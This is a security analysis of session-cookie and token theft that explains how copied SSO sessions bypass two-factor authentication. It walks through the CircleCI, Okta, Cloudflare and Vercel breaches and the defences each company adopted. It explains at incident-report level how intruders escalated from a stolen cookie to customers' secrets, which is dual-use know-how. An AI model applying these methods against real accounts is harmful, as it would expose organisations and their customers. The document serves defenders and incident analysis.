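# Stolen session tokens from an engineer's laptop as a way into developer platforms and AI labs

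## What a signed-in session is, and why a copy of it gets past two-factor authentication

In session theft, an intruder copies the data that marks a browser as signed in and uses the copy to act as the victim. The intruder doesn't need the password or the second check, such as a code from a phone, that two-factor authentication (2FA, also called multi-factor authentication or MFA) adds, because the victim has already passed both. In December 2022 an intruder got into CircleCI, a company that builds and tests other firms' software, this way, after malware on an engineer's laptop copied what CircleCI (2023) called a "valid, 2FA-backed SSO session". AI labs have engineers in a similar position, with access to source code, build systems and, in some cases, model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

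A session is the period after sign-in during which a service treats a browser or program as an already verified user. Sessions exist mostly for convenience, but doing away with them would also create security risks. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people who must repeatedly present their credentials find workarounds, such as letting the computer remember the PIN that was meant to show they were present.

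### One engineer signs in

Take an engineer who opens the dashboard of a build service at nine in the morning. Her employer uses single sign-on (SSO), an arrangement in which one sign-in at a central service opens many applications. The central service is the identity provider; Okta is a well-known one. It checks the user and vouches for her to the applications. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft NIST report, break the usual exchange into six steps:

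1. Her browser asks the build service for the dashboard.
2. The build service has no session for this browser, so it redirects her to the identity provider.
3. The identity provider looks up the sign-in policy for that application and asks for her password and second factor.
4. She supplies both, and the identity provider issues a digitally signed statement about her, known as an assertion or identity token.
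5. Her browser carries the statement to the build service, which verifies the signature and checks its own access rules.
6. The build service opens the dashboard.

The build service never handles her password or second factor. It relies on the signed statement, which names the issuer, the user and the intended application, and gives the time of her last sign-in and the statement's validity period. Microsoft's incident responders explain that in Microsoft's system, the token also records that the user completed MFA.

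She now has two sessions, one with the identity provider and one with the build service. Each has its own session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every request to show that the request belongs to that session. If she opens her company's code repository at 9:10, the identity provider recognises its cookie and can issue a new statement without asking her anything, and the repository then starts a third session.

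Under the NIST guidelines, these sessions are independent, so ending the one at the identity provider does not end the one at the application, or vice versa. If the application's session expires while the identity provider's is still live, the identity provider may confirm the engineer's identity again without a new prompt. A copy of the build service's cookie gives access to the build service. A copy of the identity provider's cookie is much more useful to an attacker, because it can start new sessions at any connected application that does not require a fresh sign-in.

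Programs other than browsers, such as desktop mail clients and command-line tools, often hold tokens instead of cookies. An access token gives access to a particular resource for a short time. The program uses a refresh token to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, which keeps the engineer signed in for longer. Microsoft advises customers to protect the longer-lived sign-in tokens first, because they can last for weeks or months. NIST adds that access and refresh tokens may stay valid long after the session has ended and the user has left the application.

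How easily a service can end a session early depends on where it keeps the session's details. In one design, the cookie carries only a random identifier and the server keeps the record, so deleting the record ends the session. In the other, the token contains the signed details, and an application can accept it without consulting a central server. Large systems tend to use the second design because it handles heavy traffic better and works across organisations. However, it makes revocation harder, which means ending a session or token on the server before it expires. Many access tokens may derive from one compromised identity token, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid call cutting all of them off "extremely complicated if not technically impossible".

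### Why nobody asks for the second factor again

An ordinary session cookie is a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who holds a copy, with no further proof of identity. The term comes from the standards for OAuth, a system that lets one application act on a user's account in another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. Copying a cookie leaves the original in place and working, so the owner won't find anything missing.

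An attacker has almost no chance of guessing such a cookie. NIST requires session secrets to contain at least 64 bits from an approved random generator, which gives about 18 billion billion possible values, but a secret's length doesn't make it any harder to copy.

The engineer needed the second factor to get the cookie. After that, the build service checks the cookie on each request, without involving her phone or password. NIST's guidelines state that cookies are "not authenticators". They show that a sign-in took place, but not who is sending the current request. The guidelines do allow for sessions in which the browser proves that it holds a secret without sending it, as in Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), but plain cookies do not work that way.

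The following timeline shows what a copied cookie looks like from the build service's end.

| Time | What happens | What reaches the build service |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The engineer signs in at her office with password and second factor | A valid signed statement from the identity provider; the service starts a session and sends her browser a cookie |
| 9:20 | Malware on her laptop copies the cookie and sends it to the intruder | Nothing |
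| 9:30 | The intruder, in another country, loads the copy into a browser and opens the dashboard | A request with a valid cookie, from an unfamiliar network address and perhaps a different kind of browser |
| 9:31 | The engineer opens a build log | A request with the same valid cookie, from her usual address |

The service can't detect the copying at 9:20, because it happens entirely on the laptop and the intruder's own connection. At 9:30 the cookie is genuine and unexpired, so a service that checks only the cookie will serve the page.

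Evidence of theft comes from the circumstances of the request. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, suggests looking for session tokens used without a matching MFA event, unusual locations or devices, and sudden changes of software, such as a session that moves from Chrome to a command-line tool. Microsoft's responders mention "impossible travel" alerts, which fire when an account appears in two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. Requests from two countries a minute apart should trigger one. None of these signs proves theft, because an employee who switches on a VPN can also appear to jump between countries. An intruder can also avoid location alerts by sending traffic through an address near the victim. To avoid missing real thefts, Microsoft makes its detector for anomalous tokens so sensitive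 that it produces more false alarms than the company's other alerts.

MITRE says a stolen cookie bypasses "some" multi-factor protocols. An application can still require step-up authentication, a fresh proof of identity before a sensitive action in an existing session. Microsoft's guidance on protecting tokens recommends this for operations such as activating an administrator role. An intruder with only the cookie could then read the dashboard but not perform the protected action.

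### Passwords, relayed sign-ins and other stolen credentials

An intruder with a stolen password has to begin at step 3 of the sign-in, where the identity provider asks for the second factor, and often gets no further. Passwords are still the usual target. Microsoft says more than 99 per cent of the attacks it observes are password-based, while its 2024 estimate for token theft was 39,000 incidents a day. It expects attackers to turn to tokens as stronger sign-in methods make passwords less useful.

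A phishing page can also steal a session by relaying the sign-in, a method that security companies call adversary-in-the-middle. The victim types her password and code into a false page, which passes them to the real identity provider and keeps the session token that comes back. The intruder gets a working session, much as in the 9:20 theft, but the victim's laptop may have no malware on it. The relay depends on her visiting the wrong site during sign-in, so a defence that recognises the wrong site could stop it. That defence would not stop malware that waits until she has signed in at the right one.

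OAuth tokens, API keys and cloud credentials are used mainly by programs. An OAuth token lets one application act on a user's account in another. A build service, for example, may use one to fetch a customer's code from GitHub. An API key identifies a program to a service, and a cloud credential gives control over rented servers or storage. A thief can take any of these from a server or a configuration file without access to an engineer's browser. A second factor is of little help here, because programs often run when nobody is there to approve a prompt. In an intrusion at a developer platform, the intruder often gets in with an engineer's stolen session and then steals the programs' credentials.

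### How infostealers collect sessions

The malware that copies sessions is usually an infostealer, a program that copies saved passwords, cookies and tokens from a computer and sends them to an attacker. Most often, someone installs it unknowingly. Microsoft's guidance concentrates on malicious websites, harmful links and files in email, and pirated software. Microsoft's incident responders worry particularly about personal computers that employees also use for work, because their employer cannot see what is running on them and one infection can expose both private and corporate accounts.

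Once the malware is running, the browser has few ways to keep a cookie from it. The browser must be able to read the cookie in order to send it, and sophisticated malware can read the same files and memory. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), written for Google, says that software alone offers "no reliable way to prevent cookie exfiltration" on any operating system. The article promotes a Google product, but the reasoning does not depend on it.

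The person who infects a laptop may not be the one who uses the stolen session. Criminals can rent infostealers, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that sellers package the stolen data for underground markets, where access to a corporate environment can cost thousands of dollars per account. Estimates of how much is stolen come from companies that sell protection against this theft. Recorded Future's *2025 Identity Threat Landscape Report* counted 276 million stolen credentials that came with active session cookies, 31 per cent of all those it traced to malware, and an average of 87 credentials per infected device. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 1.7 billion credentials from 7.4 million devices in six months, or about 230 per device. The two firms must be counting differently, so their figures are useful only as rough orders of magnitude. By both counts, a single infected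 machine typically yields dozens of credentials or more.

### What a build platform holds for its customers

A developer platform is a service that stores, builds or deploys other organisations' software and holds the secrets needed to do so. A customer who connects a project to a build service wants it to fetch private code, run tests and perhaps install the finished program on the customer's servers, and nearly every one of these jobs requires a credential. CircleCI's account of its intrusion lists typical examples: OAuth tokens for GitHub, tokens for the code host Bitbucket and for Amazon's cloud, SSH keys (which open remote machines and code repositories), and environment variables (settings a customer passes to a build, often including passwords and keys). Encrypting these secrets gives only limited protection, because the platform has to decrypt a secret before a build can use it.

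Most customers of such a platform share the same underlying systems, and some of the platform's engineers need access to those systems to keep them running. The damage from a stolen session therefore depends heavily on the engineer's access. A session stolen from an engineer at one customer exposes that customer's projects, but one stolen from a platform engineer with production access may lead to the secrets of every customer in the shared store, possibly thousands of organisations. Those secrets work on other systems, whose logs the platform cannot read. CircleCI told all its customers to replace their secrets and acknowledged that it could not tell whether anyone had used the stolen ones against them.

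### Three attackers

Whether a defence works depends heavily on what the intruder does once the malware is on the laptop. Ackerman and colleagues describe malware that takes the cookies already in the browser and malware that waits for the user to sign in to new accounts. An intruder could also leave the cookies where they are. Each control can be tested against these three approaches.

An intruder may copy a session once and use it from another machine, as in the timeline above. If the build service ends that session at 10:00, the copy stops working, but anything the intruder took or created before then may still be useful to them.

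In repeat theft, the malware stays on the laptop and copies each new session as it is created. If the service ends the session at 10:00 and the engineer signs in again with her second factor at 10:05, the intruder soon has the new cookie too.

An intruder operating through the engineer's laptop sends requests directly from it and copies nothing off the machine. The build service receives a valid cookie from the usual address and device, and possibly the usual browser. In the timeline, the intruder's request at 9:30 would look the same as the engineer's at 9:31.

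## The CircleCI intrusion, step by step

Nearly all the public information about the intruder's movements comes from the account CircleCI published on 13 January 2023, nine days after it first warned customers. The company based the account on its own authentication, network and monitoring records and on logs that its partners analysed, and it hired outside specialists to check the findings. The times below are in UTC and come from CircleCI. The entry for 27 December comes from Moisset (2023), written for the security company Snyk, a partner and customer of CircleCI.

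| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2022 | Malware infects the engineer's laptop |
| 19 December | The intruder gets in and looks around |
| 22 December | The intruder copies out customers' secrets, the last activity CircleCI can see in its production systems |
| 27 December | Someone uses a decoy Amazon key that a customer had placed in his CircleCI account |
| 29 December | A customer reports suspicious activity involving a GitHub OAuth token |
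| 30 December | CircleCI learns that an intruder has that customer's token |
| 31 December, 04:00 | CircleCI starts replacing all its customers' GitHub OAuth tokens |
| 4 January 2023, 16:35 | With the scope of the intrusion established, CircleCI shuts off the engineer's access |
| 4 January, 18:30 | CircleCI removes production access from nearly all employees |
| 4 January, 22:30 | CircleCI finishes replacing production machines that the intruder might have reached |
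| 5 January, 02:30 | CircleCI tells customers to replace their secrets |
| 7 January, 07:30 | CircleCI finishes replacing the GitHub OAuth tokens |

### From the laptop to the customers' secrets

CircleCI's antivirus software missed the malware. The company later told customers to search for a file called PTX-Player.dmg and a program called PTX.app. A .dmg file is a disk image, commonly used to install programs on a Mac, and SentinelOne, a security company, also describes the case as cookie theft from a Mac. The file's name suggests a fake media player, but CircleCI does not say where it came from or whether the engineer opened it. Press reports such as SecurityWeek's *CircleCI Hacked via Malware on Employee Laptop* (2023) call the program an infostealer, but CircleCI does not. CircleCI says the program stole session cookies, but not how long it ran.

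CircleCI says the intruder used the stolen session from "a remote location". The company listed eight network addresses that the intruder used, along with three hosting companies and Mullvad, a commercial VPN service. At least some of the intruder's activity therefore came from outside the engineer's laptop, and a location alert might have caught it. CircleCI mentions no such alert at the time, and says it later added monitoring for the intruder's patterns of behaviour.

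The engineer's regular duties included generating production access tokens, which are credentials for the live systems that serve customers. CircleCI says the intruder could reach databases holding customers' environment variables, tokens and keys because the engineer had this permission. Nothing in CircleCI's account supports The Daily Swig's description of the tokens as "forged" in *How the build pipeline was compromised*. The system would issue a genuine token to anyone logged in as the engineer, so the intruder did not have to find a flaw in the production systems to get this far.

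The stolen data was encrypted at rest, meaning it was unreadable on disk without a key. This encryption protects against someone who steals a disk or copies a database file, but a program that decrypts secrets for builds usually keeps the key in memory while it runs. The intruder extracted encryption keys from one such running process. CircleCI does not say which process, or what level of access the intruder needed to read its memory.

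According to CircleCI, the keys let the intruder "potentially" read the data, and the intruder almost certainly did read some of it. One sign is the misuse of the customer's GitHub token, which CircleCI learned of on 30 December. Another is an email alert that Daniel Hückmann, a security engineer, received on 27 December about a fake Amazon key he had put in his CircleCI account as a decoy (SC Media, 2023). Nobody has a legitimate reason to use such a key, so any attempt to use it sends its owner a warning. By 6 January, other customers had also detected misuse of Amazon credentials through decoys, according to The Stack (2023). If these credentials came from the data taken on 22 December, someone must have decrypted them first.

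*CircleCI Security Incident* (2023), written by the volunteers at conda-forge, a CircleCI customer that runs a large public collection of software packages, states that most of the secrets left CircleCI's servers "in plain text". CircleCI instead described encrypted data and separately stolen keys, though the result for customers was much the same.

### Thirteen days before CircleCI closed the account

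The thefts of 22 December went unnoticed at CircleCI for a week, over Christmas, until a customer reported suspicious GitHub activity. Hückmann's decoy had gone off two days before that report, but it is unclear from these accounts whether he was that customer. CircleCI later wrote that its tools had allowed it to diagnose the intrusion comprehensively, but they had not alerted it to the thefts.

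After confirming that an intruder held the customer's token, CircleCI began replacing every customer's GitHub OAuth token, though it did not yet know whether anyone else was affected. This took a week because GitHub limits how many requests a program can send in a given time, and the work remained slow even after CircleCI worked with GitHub to raise the limit.

The engineer's account stayed open until 4 January, six days after the customer's warning. CircleCI has no record of the intruder in its production systems during that time, so the open account may have led to no further damage there. The stolen secrets, however, still worked on customers' systems. In *CircleCI security alert* (2023), Zuber, the company's chief technology officer, told customers on the evening of 4 January, California time, to replace every secret they had stored with the service. When some customers complained about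 the hour, he answered that CircleCI had chosen to release the information as fast as possible.

By 31 December, CircleCI was worried enough to replace all the GitHub tokens, but it could not replace customers' SSH keys or cloud credentials for them. A provisional warning that day would have given customers almost five more days to protect the systems those keys and credentials gave access to, although CircleCI could reasonably have wanted to understand the intrusion before asking all its customers to do days of work.

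The first warning also had customers check too short a stretch of their logs. Zuber asked them to start from 21 December, two days after the intruder's first recorded access. CircleCI's full report changed the start date to 16 December, when the malware infected the laptop. The change probably mattered little for most customers, since their secrets did not leave CircleCI until 22 December, but anyone who had finished checking had to check five more days.

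### What customers had to replace

On 5 and 6 January, CircleCI cancelled the tokens it had issued. Atlassian, the company behind Bitbucket, expired the Bitbucket tokens, and Amazon emailed customers lists of keys the intruder might have taken. Customers had to cancel the remaining tokens and keys themselves. Zuber warned them that deleting a key from CircleCI was not enough, because the stolen copy would keep working until they cancelled the key on the system it opened.

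Britain's Ministry of Justice took 673 hours, or about four weeks, to repair the exposure the CircleCI intrusion caused on its cloud platform, according to *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023). The platform's users relied on CircleCI to install their software.

The repair caused an outage of about five days at conda-forge. The project gives each package's build repository a token for uploading new versions, and it had stored those tokens with CircleCI. Because several build services used the same token, conda-forge could not cancel CircleCI's copy without cutting off the others. It also allowed each repository only one valid token at a time, so when a bug in one of its automated programs lost a large share of the new tokens, the old ones could not serve as a fallback. The volunteers found no tampered packages, but published a list of everything uploaded between 19 December and 13 January so that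 cautious users could remove it.

Datadog, a company that monitors other firms' cloud systems, found that the exposed material included an old private signing key and its passphrase. Signing keys let customers' computers check that a software package comes from its publisher, so a thief might have been able to pass off a malicious package as Datadog's. SecurityWeek reported that Datadog had seen no sign of misuse by 12 January.

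By the time CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of unauthorised access to their other systems. The true number may be higher, because customers had only about nine days from the first warning to find the misuse in their own logs, connect it with CircleCI and report it. CircleCI also advised customers to check their GitHub logs for repo.download_zip, an action that downloads a whole code repository as a single file. A customer who found it might have had its source code stolen as well as its secrets, and replacing the secrets would not undo the theft of the code.

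### What CircleCI has not disclosed

CircleCI established that the malware stole a session, that the engineer had already passed a second factor, and that the intruder used the engineer's permissions to reach production data. It did not disclose how the malware arrived, whether the second factor was a code, a phone prompt or a hardware security key, how long its sessions and production tokens stayed valid, or how many customers' secrets were in the databases the intruder copied. The term "SSO session" is also unclear, because it could mean the engineer's session with the identity provider or with a single application.

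These gaps make it hard to explain how the intruder kept access. The malware infected the laptop on a Friday. The intruder's first recorded access was the following Monday, and the intruder stole data that Thursday, six days after the infection. CircleCI does not say when the malware copied the cookie, so the stolen session may have been less than six days old by then. There are three plausible explanations for how the access lasted.

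The malware may have copied one cookie on the Friday, and the intruder may have used it until the following Thursday. The session would have had to stay valid for about six days, which is not unusual. SentinelOne notes that browsers and many workplace applications, including Slack and Zoom, let users stay signed in until they choose to sign out. CircleCI's plan to work on "reducing session trust" fits this explanation, although a company might do that after any session theft.

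The malware may have stayed on the laptop and copied a new cookie each time the engineer signed in, in which case each session could have been as short as a working day. This would fit the quiet weekend, because the malware may have had nothing useful to copy until the engineer signed in on Monday. But the intruder may instead have had a cookie on Friday and needed a few days to work out what it gave access to. Antivirus software had missed the malware, so it could have kept running, but CircleCI does not say that the malware stole more than one session.

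The intruder may have needed the session only briefly on Monday, to generate a production token, and then used that token until Thursday. The token would have had to last three days, but the session could have expired within the hour. This explanation has one advantage over the others because CircleCI names the power to generate production tokens as part of the route. The company also promised to make its permissions "more ephemeral" so that stolen tokens would be less useful, which suggests that some permissions had lasted longer than necessary. CircleCI does not say when the intruder generated a token or how long one lasted.

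More than one of these explanations could be true. Sign-in records would show whether the intruder used the same session on Monday and Thursday, and token records would show when each production token was issued and expired. CircleCI says it examined its authentication logs, so it may know the answer, but its report does not settle the question. Other companies therefore cannot be sure which defence would have helped most. A shorter session limit would do far more against one long-lived cookie than against malware that kept collecting new ones.

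### Who did it

CircleCI named no attacker. The only public attribution since then appears to be a remark by Matthew Kennedy, a Microsoft analyst, in *North Korea Threat Landscape Update* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. He described the breaches at CircleCI and JumpCloud, a company that manages other firms' user accounts and devices, as "reported by those companies as attributable to Jade Sleet", Microsoft's name for a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency. CircleCI's report contains no such attribution, so Kennedy probably meant that the companies had reported the breaches and that Microsoft blamed the group. He gave no evidence for the attribution on the podcast.

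The attribution to North Korea is much better documented for JumpCloud than for CircleCI, where no comparable set of findings supports it. Axios' *North Korean hackers linked to U.S. IT firm breach* (2023) reported that JumpCloud had confirmed North Korean involvement, and that a SentinelOne researcher and CrowdStrike, which was working with JumpCloud, had reached the same conclusion. Mandiant, another security company, agreed that the hackers were probably trying to reach JumpCloud's cryptocurrency customers.

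Some details of the intrusion fit Jade Sleet, the group that the US government calls TraderTraitor. Wiz's *TraderTraitor*, a cloud security company's history of the group, describes it stealing session cookies from a developer in 2024 to get into Ginco, a company linked to a cryptocurrency exchange. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of GitHub users with an interest in cryptocurrency* (2023) records North Korean hackers disguising malicious code as media players, and the file on the CircleCI engineer's laptop was called PTX-Player. But many criminals steal cookies, and a fake media player is not a distinctive disguise. Wiz's history does not list CircleCI among the group's victims, and the entry for the intrusion in Wiz's incident database (2023) names no attacker, even though it lists the podcast as a reference. Microsoft may have unpublished evidence, but unless it publishes that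 evidence, Jade Sleet remains only a plausible suspect.

### The fixes

CircleCI said it had set its antivirus and device-management software to detect and block the behaviour of this malware, which would help against the same program but not necessarily against a different one. It also said it had cut the number of employees with production access and added step-up authentication for those who kept it, so a stolen session alone should no longer be enough to reach production. CircleCI calls these authentication checks "additional", so it may have had some before the intrusion, but it does not say whether the intruder got past any.

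Under the plan for more ephemeral permissions, an engineer who needs production access for an hour can receive it for just that hour, so a session stolen the next day doesn't include that access. This would not help much if the intruder could request the permission again while posing as the engineer, so it works best together with step-up authentication.

For customers, CircleCI planned to rotate OAuth tokens automatically and periodically, and to move from GitHub OAuth tokens to GitHub apps, which allow narrower permissions. It also urged customers to use OpenID Connect (OIDC), which lets a build prove its identity to a cloud provider and receive a temporary credential. Customers who use OIDC don't have to store long-lived cloud keys with CircleCI, where they could be stolen. None of the announced measures specifically addresses the exposure of encryption keys in a running process's memory,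 the weakness that defeated encryption at rest.

### A systems failure

CircleCI wrote in its report that although the attacker had exploited one employee's laptop, "a security incident is a systems failure". The sequence of events supports this. The engineer had completed the two-factor authentication that CircleCI required, but the intruder still got in. The antivirus software missed the malware, and the engineer's job required permission to generate production tokens. At most, the engineer could have prevented the infection, and nobody outside CircleCI can say whether even that was realistic without knowing how the malware arrived. A company with many engineers has to expect that one of them will eventually run something malicious.

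If the failure lay in the systems, CircleCI was responsible, but the report is less direct about that. It calls the attack "sophisticated". Extracting keys from a running process does take some skill, but criminals can rent malware that copies cookies, and the attacker got from the cookie to production through permissions that CircleCI had granted. The Daily Swig reported two reactions from security specialists, both of which seem fair. Some criticised the company for failing to apply adequate access controls to its production systems, while others praised it for publishing so much detail.

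The volunteers at conda-forge concluded that they would have avoided the incident if they had removed their secrets from CircleCI, which they had been phasing out for quite a while.

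## Sessions and tokens stolen through identity, support and software suppliers

The CircleCI intruder took a session from the engineer's laptop. In the autumn of 2023, another intruder found working sessions in files held by Okta, the identity provider. Customers had sent Okta the files when asking for technical help.

When a website malfunctions, support staff may ask the customer for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, which records the traffic between the customer's browser and the site. Staff use it to replay what the customer did and find the fault. The file can include cookies, so anyone who opens it before the session ends may be able to use the customer's session. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, advised customers in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* to strip cookies and tokens from HAR files before sharing them.

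### The password in a personal Google profile

The intruder got into Okta's support system through a service account (an account meant for a program rather than a person) that could view and update customers' support cases. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, explained that an Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password had ended up in the employee's personal Google account. Chrome can copy saved passwords to every device that uses the same profile, so a password saved at work may also be on a home computer that the employer does not manage.

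Bradbury thought the intruder had most likely compromised either the employee's personal Google account or a personal device. An infostealer on a home computer or a phished Google password would fit that explanation.

Between 28 September and 17 October 2023 the intruder had access to files from 134 Okta customers, fewer than 1 per cent of the total. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the intruder used to hijack sessions at five customers. Three of the five published accounts of the incident: 1Password, which makes a password manager; BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling administrators' accounts; and Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites.

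### Fourteen days of searching for the wrong event

1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, the day after the intruder got in. Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. On 2 October BeyondTrust reported an attack, and a day later it told Okta that the support system was probably compromised. Okta's deputy chief information security officer, Charlotte Wylie, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that the company at first did not believe BeyondTrust's alert resulted from a breach of Okta's own systems.

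Okta's support system logged the thefts, but the company's investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because they looked at who had opened the support cases and then at the logs linked to those cases. When someone opened a file from inside a case, the system recorded one type of event, tied to that file. When someone opened the same file from the Files tab, as the intruder did, the system recorded a different type of event with a different record number.

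On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta a network address that the intruder had used. Okta found the service account on 16 October by searching for that address. It disabled the account the next day and revoked the session tokens in the files it knew the intruder had taken.

The same quirk probably misled 1Password. Okta's logs seemed to show that its support engineer had opened 1Password's HAR file only after the attack. 1Password's security team tested the logs by downloading the file from the support case, but did not test the Files tab. The download appeared in the logs, so 1Password ruled out access through the support engineer's account. Its *Security Incident report* (2023) gave malware or some other compromise of its own employee's laptop as the leading theory, although a scan of the laptop had found nothing. Two days later, after Okta had disclosed its breach, 1Password added a note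 withdrawing the theory.

Okta corrected its count of the damage twice. On 18 October it noticed that its logs lacked the final hours of the intruder's access, and the missing entries showed more downloaded files. In November its staff re-ran the reports the intruder had run and found that one of the intruder's downloads was larger than their own copy. The intruder had removed the report's filters and obtained the names and email addresses of all users of the support system, except those in a separate system for some government customers. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) warns that many of these users were Okta administrators, which made the list useful for phishing.

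### What the intruder did with three customers' sessions

At 1Password, the intruder used the session in the HAR file to enter the administrators' part of the company's Okta system early on 29 September. Okta blocked an attempt to open the IT worker's personal dashboard. The intruder then changed and activated a connection to a second identity provider, Google, and requested a list of administrators. That request triggered an email to the IT worker, who had not asked for the list and so alerted the security team.

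The connection to Google could have let the intruder back in after the stolen session ended. Once Okta accepts sign-ins from a second identity provider, anyone with a suitable account at that provider can sign in through it. 1Password knew of earlier attacks in which intruders had set up such a connection to impersonate employees. It removed the connection over the weekend, and the intruder returned on Monday 2 October and tried to use it, but failed. 1Password does not know whether the intruder had a Google account that would have worked. Canahuati (2023), in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password*, reported that the intruder had reached no user data and that further logs from Okta showed no effect on the company's Google systems.

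1Password also tested whether the HAR file alone would have been enough. An IT worker made a new one, and the security team loaded its cookies into a browser and repeated the intruder's actions.

The attack on BeyondTrust began within 30 minutes of an administrator uploading a HAR file at Okta's request. According to BeyondTrust (2023), the administrator signed in with FIDO2, the standard behind hardware security keys, but the session in the file had already passed that check. The intruder connected from an address in Malaysia and tried to open the administrators' console, but BeyondTrust had changed Okta's default settings so that the console opened only on company-managed devices running Okta's sign-in app. The intruder couldn't open the main dashboard either, because Okta treated opening it as a new sign-in and asked for a second factor.

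The intruder then used the stolen cookie on Okta's API, the interface through which programs send commands to Okta. BeyondTrust could not apply the console's device rule there. The intruder created a user called "svc_network_backup", a name that resembled the company's real service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring flagged the activity, and staff disabled the new account before anyone used it. BeyondTrust sells the monitoring product and advertises it in the same post, so its praise deserves some caution. Its account of the API is more useful because it shows that a device check on the console does not protect an API that accepts the same cookie.

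Cloudflare discovered an attack on its Okta system on 18 October, more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports that the intruder took a session token from a support ticket, used it to enter the system with administrator privileges, and compromised two employees' accounts there. Cloudflare said it had contained the intruder before they reached customer data or the production network. It did not say which alert had revealed the attack.

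Cloudflare and Okta disagree about when the intruder lost access to the support system. Okta disabled the service account on 17 October, but Cloudflare said the access lasted until at least 18 October. The gap in Okta's logs may explain the difference. Okta did not revoke the tokens in the files from the missing hours until 19 October, the same day it identified Cloudflare as a victim. If Cloudflare's file was one of those files, the intruder could have used its token on the 18th without accessing Okta's files again.

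All three companies noticed misuse of their own accounts before Okta told them of its breach. Similarly, a CircleCI customer noticed misuse of a GitHub token before CircleCI did. Okta later introduced a feature that makes administrators sign in again when their network changes.

### Four credentials Cloudflare did not replace

The intruder still had credentials from the Okta breach and began trying them on 14 November, although Cloudflare had believed in October that it had stopped the intruder from establishing lasting access. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admitted that Cloudflare had replaced thousands of exposed credentials but missed four (one service token and three service accounts) because it wrongly thought they were unused. They did not explain how the Okta breach had exposed credentials of this kind.

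The service token gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian systems, and one of the service accounts had administrator rights in Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking bugs and tasks. The intruder used these two credentials to get into Jira and the internal wiki on 15 November. A third credential gave access to the source code store, and the fourth gave access to an Amazon cloud environment that held no customer data.

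The intruder searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token" and opened 202 of its pages. They also read 36 Jira tickets, including some about resetting secrets, bypassing MFA and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. On 16 November they created an Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare shut off the service account. On 22 November they installed Sliver, a program for controlling a computer remotely, on the Atlassian server. Over the next day they viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and downloaded 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare couldn't confirm that the code had left the server, but treated it as stolen.

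Cloudflare's security team learned of the intruder at 16:00 on 23 November, Thanksgiving Day, from an automatic alert that someone had added the Jira service account to an administrator group two minutes earlier. The team shut down the account within 35 minutes, and the last sign of the intruder came the following morning. By then the intruder had been reading internal documents on and off for more than a week.

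Cloudflare's clean-up went far beyond the known theft. The company replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. It also replaced equipment in a São Paulo data centre that the intruder had tried and failed to enter. Cloudflare said it was guarding against anything it had overlooked in its logs. After discussions with industry and government, it blamed a nation state, but it named no country and published no evidence.

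### The support contractor's computer in January 2022

In Okta's earlier breach, a hacking group called LAPSUS$ took control of a signed-in computer belonging to Sitel, a contractor that supplied Okta with support staff. The group used remote desktop software, which lets someone view and operate one computer from another. Okta has not reported that the group copied a session. Okta (2022) compared the attack to a stranger sitting down at a computer left unattended in a coffee shop.

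In the same incident, on 20 January, someone in a new location tried to gain access by adding a password to the support engineer's Okta account. The attempt failed because the engineer did not accept the MFA prompt. The intruder did not have to pass an MFA prompt on the engineer's own machine because it was already signed in.

The outside investigators concluded that the intruder controlled the machine for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January, and in that time opened two customers' Okta systems and saw some information in Slack and Jira. Okta had first said that up to 366 customers might have been affected, counting every customer whose system any Sitel support engineer had opened over five days. The investigators found that the intruder did not manage to change any settings, reset passwords or second factors, or sign in directly to any Okta account.

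Okta had limited its support engineers' access so that they could not create or delete users, download customer databases or reach Okta's source code. The CircleCI engineer, by contrast, could generate credentials for the production systems.

### From an AI tool to Vercel's customers

The theft that reached Vercel in 2026 started with a permission an employee had given to an outside application. Vercel hosts and deploys websites and, like CircleCI, stores customers' secrets as environment variables. Context.ai offered a product called AI Office Suite, whose AI agents needed OAuth tokens to carry out tasks in a user's other applications.

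Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), published on 19 April, describes an intrusion into the company's Amazon cloud environment in March. The company hired CrowdStrike to investigate, warned one customer and shut the product down. In April, after hearing from Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace (email and documents). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions.

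The intruder then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables (Vercel, 2026). Vercel has not disclosed how the intruder got from the Google account to the Vercel one. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an outside analysis, lists single sign-on, passwords found in email or documents, and another connected tool as possibilities. This missing step matters to anyone trying to block the same route, because an OAuth token normally lets an application read or change data but not sign in as the user.

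CyberScoop observed that each company partly blamed the other. Vercel traced the incident to Context.ai, while Context.ai pointed to the Vercel settings that had let an employee grant such broad access. Both are right, because the intruder needed a token stolen from Context.ai and a Vercel account where that token had broad access.

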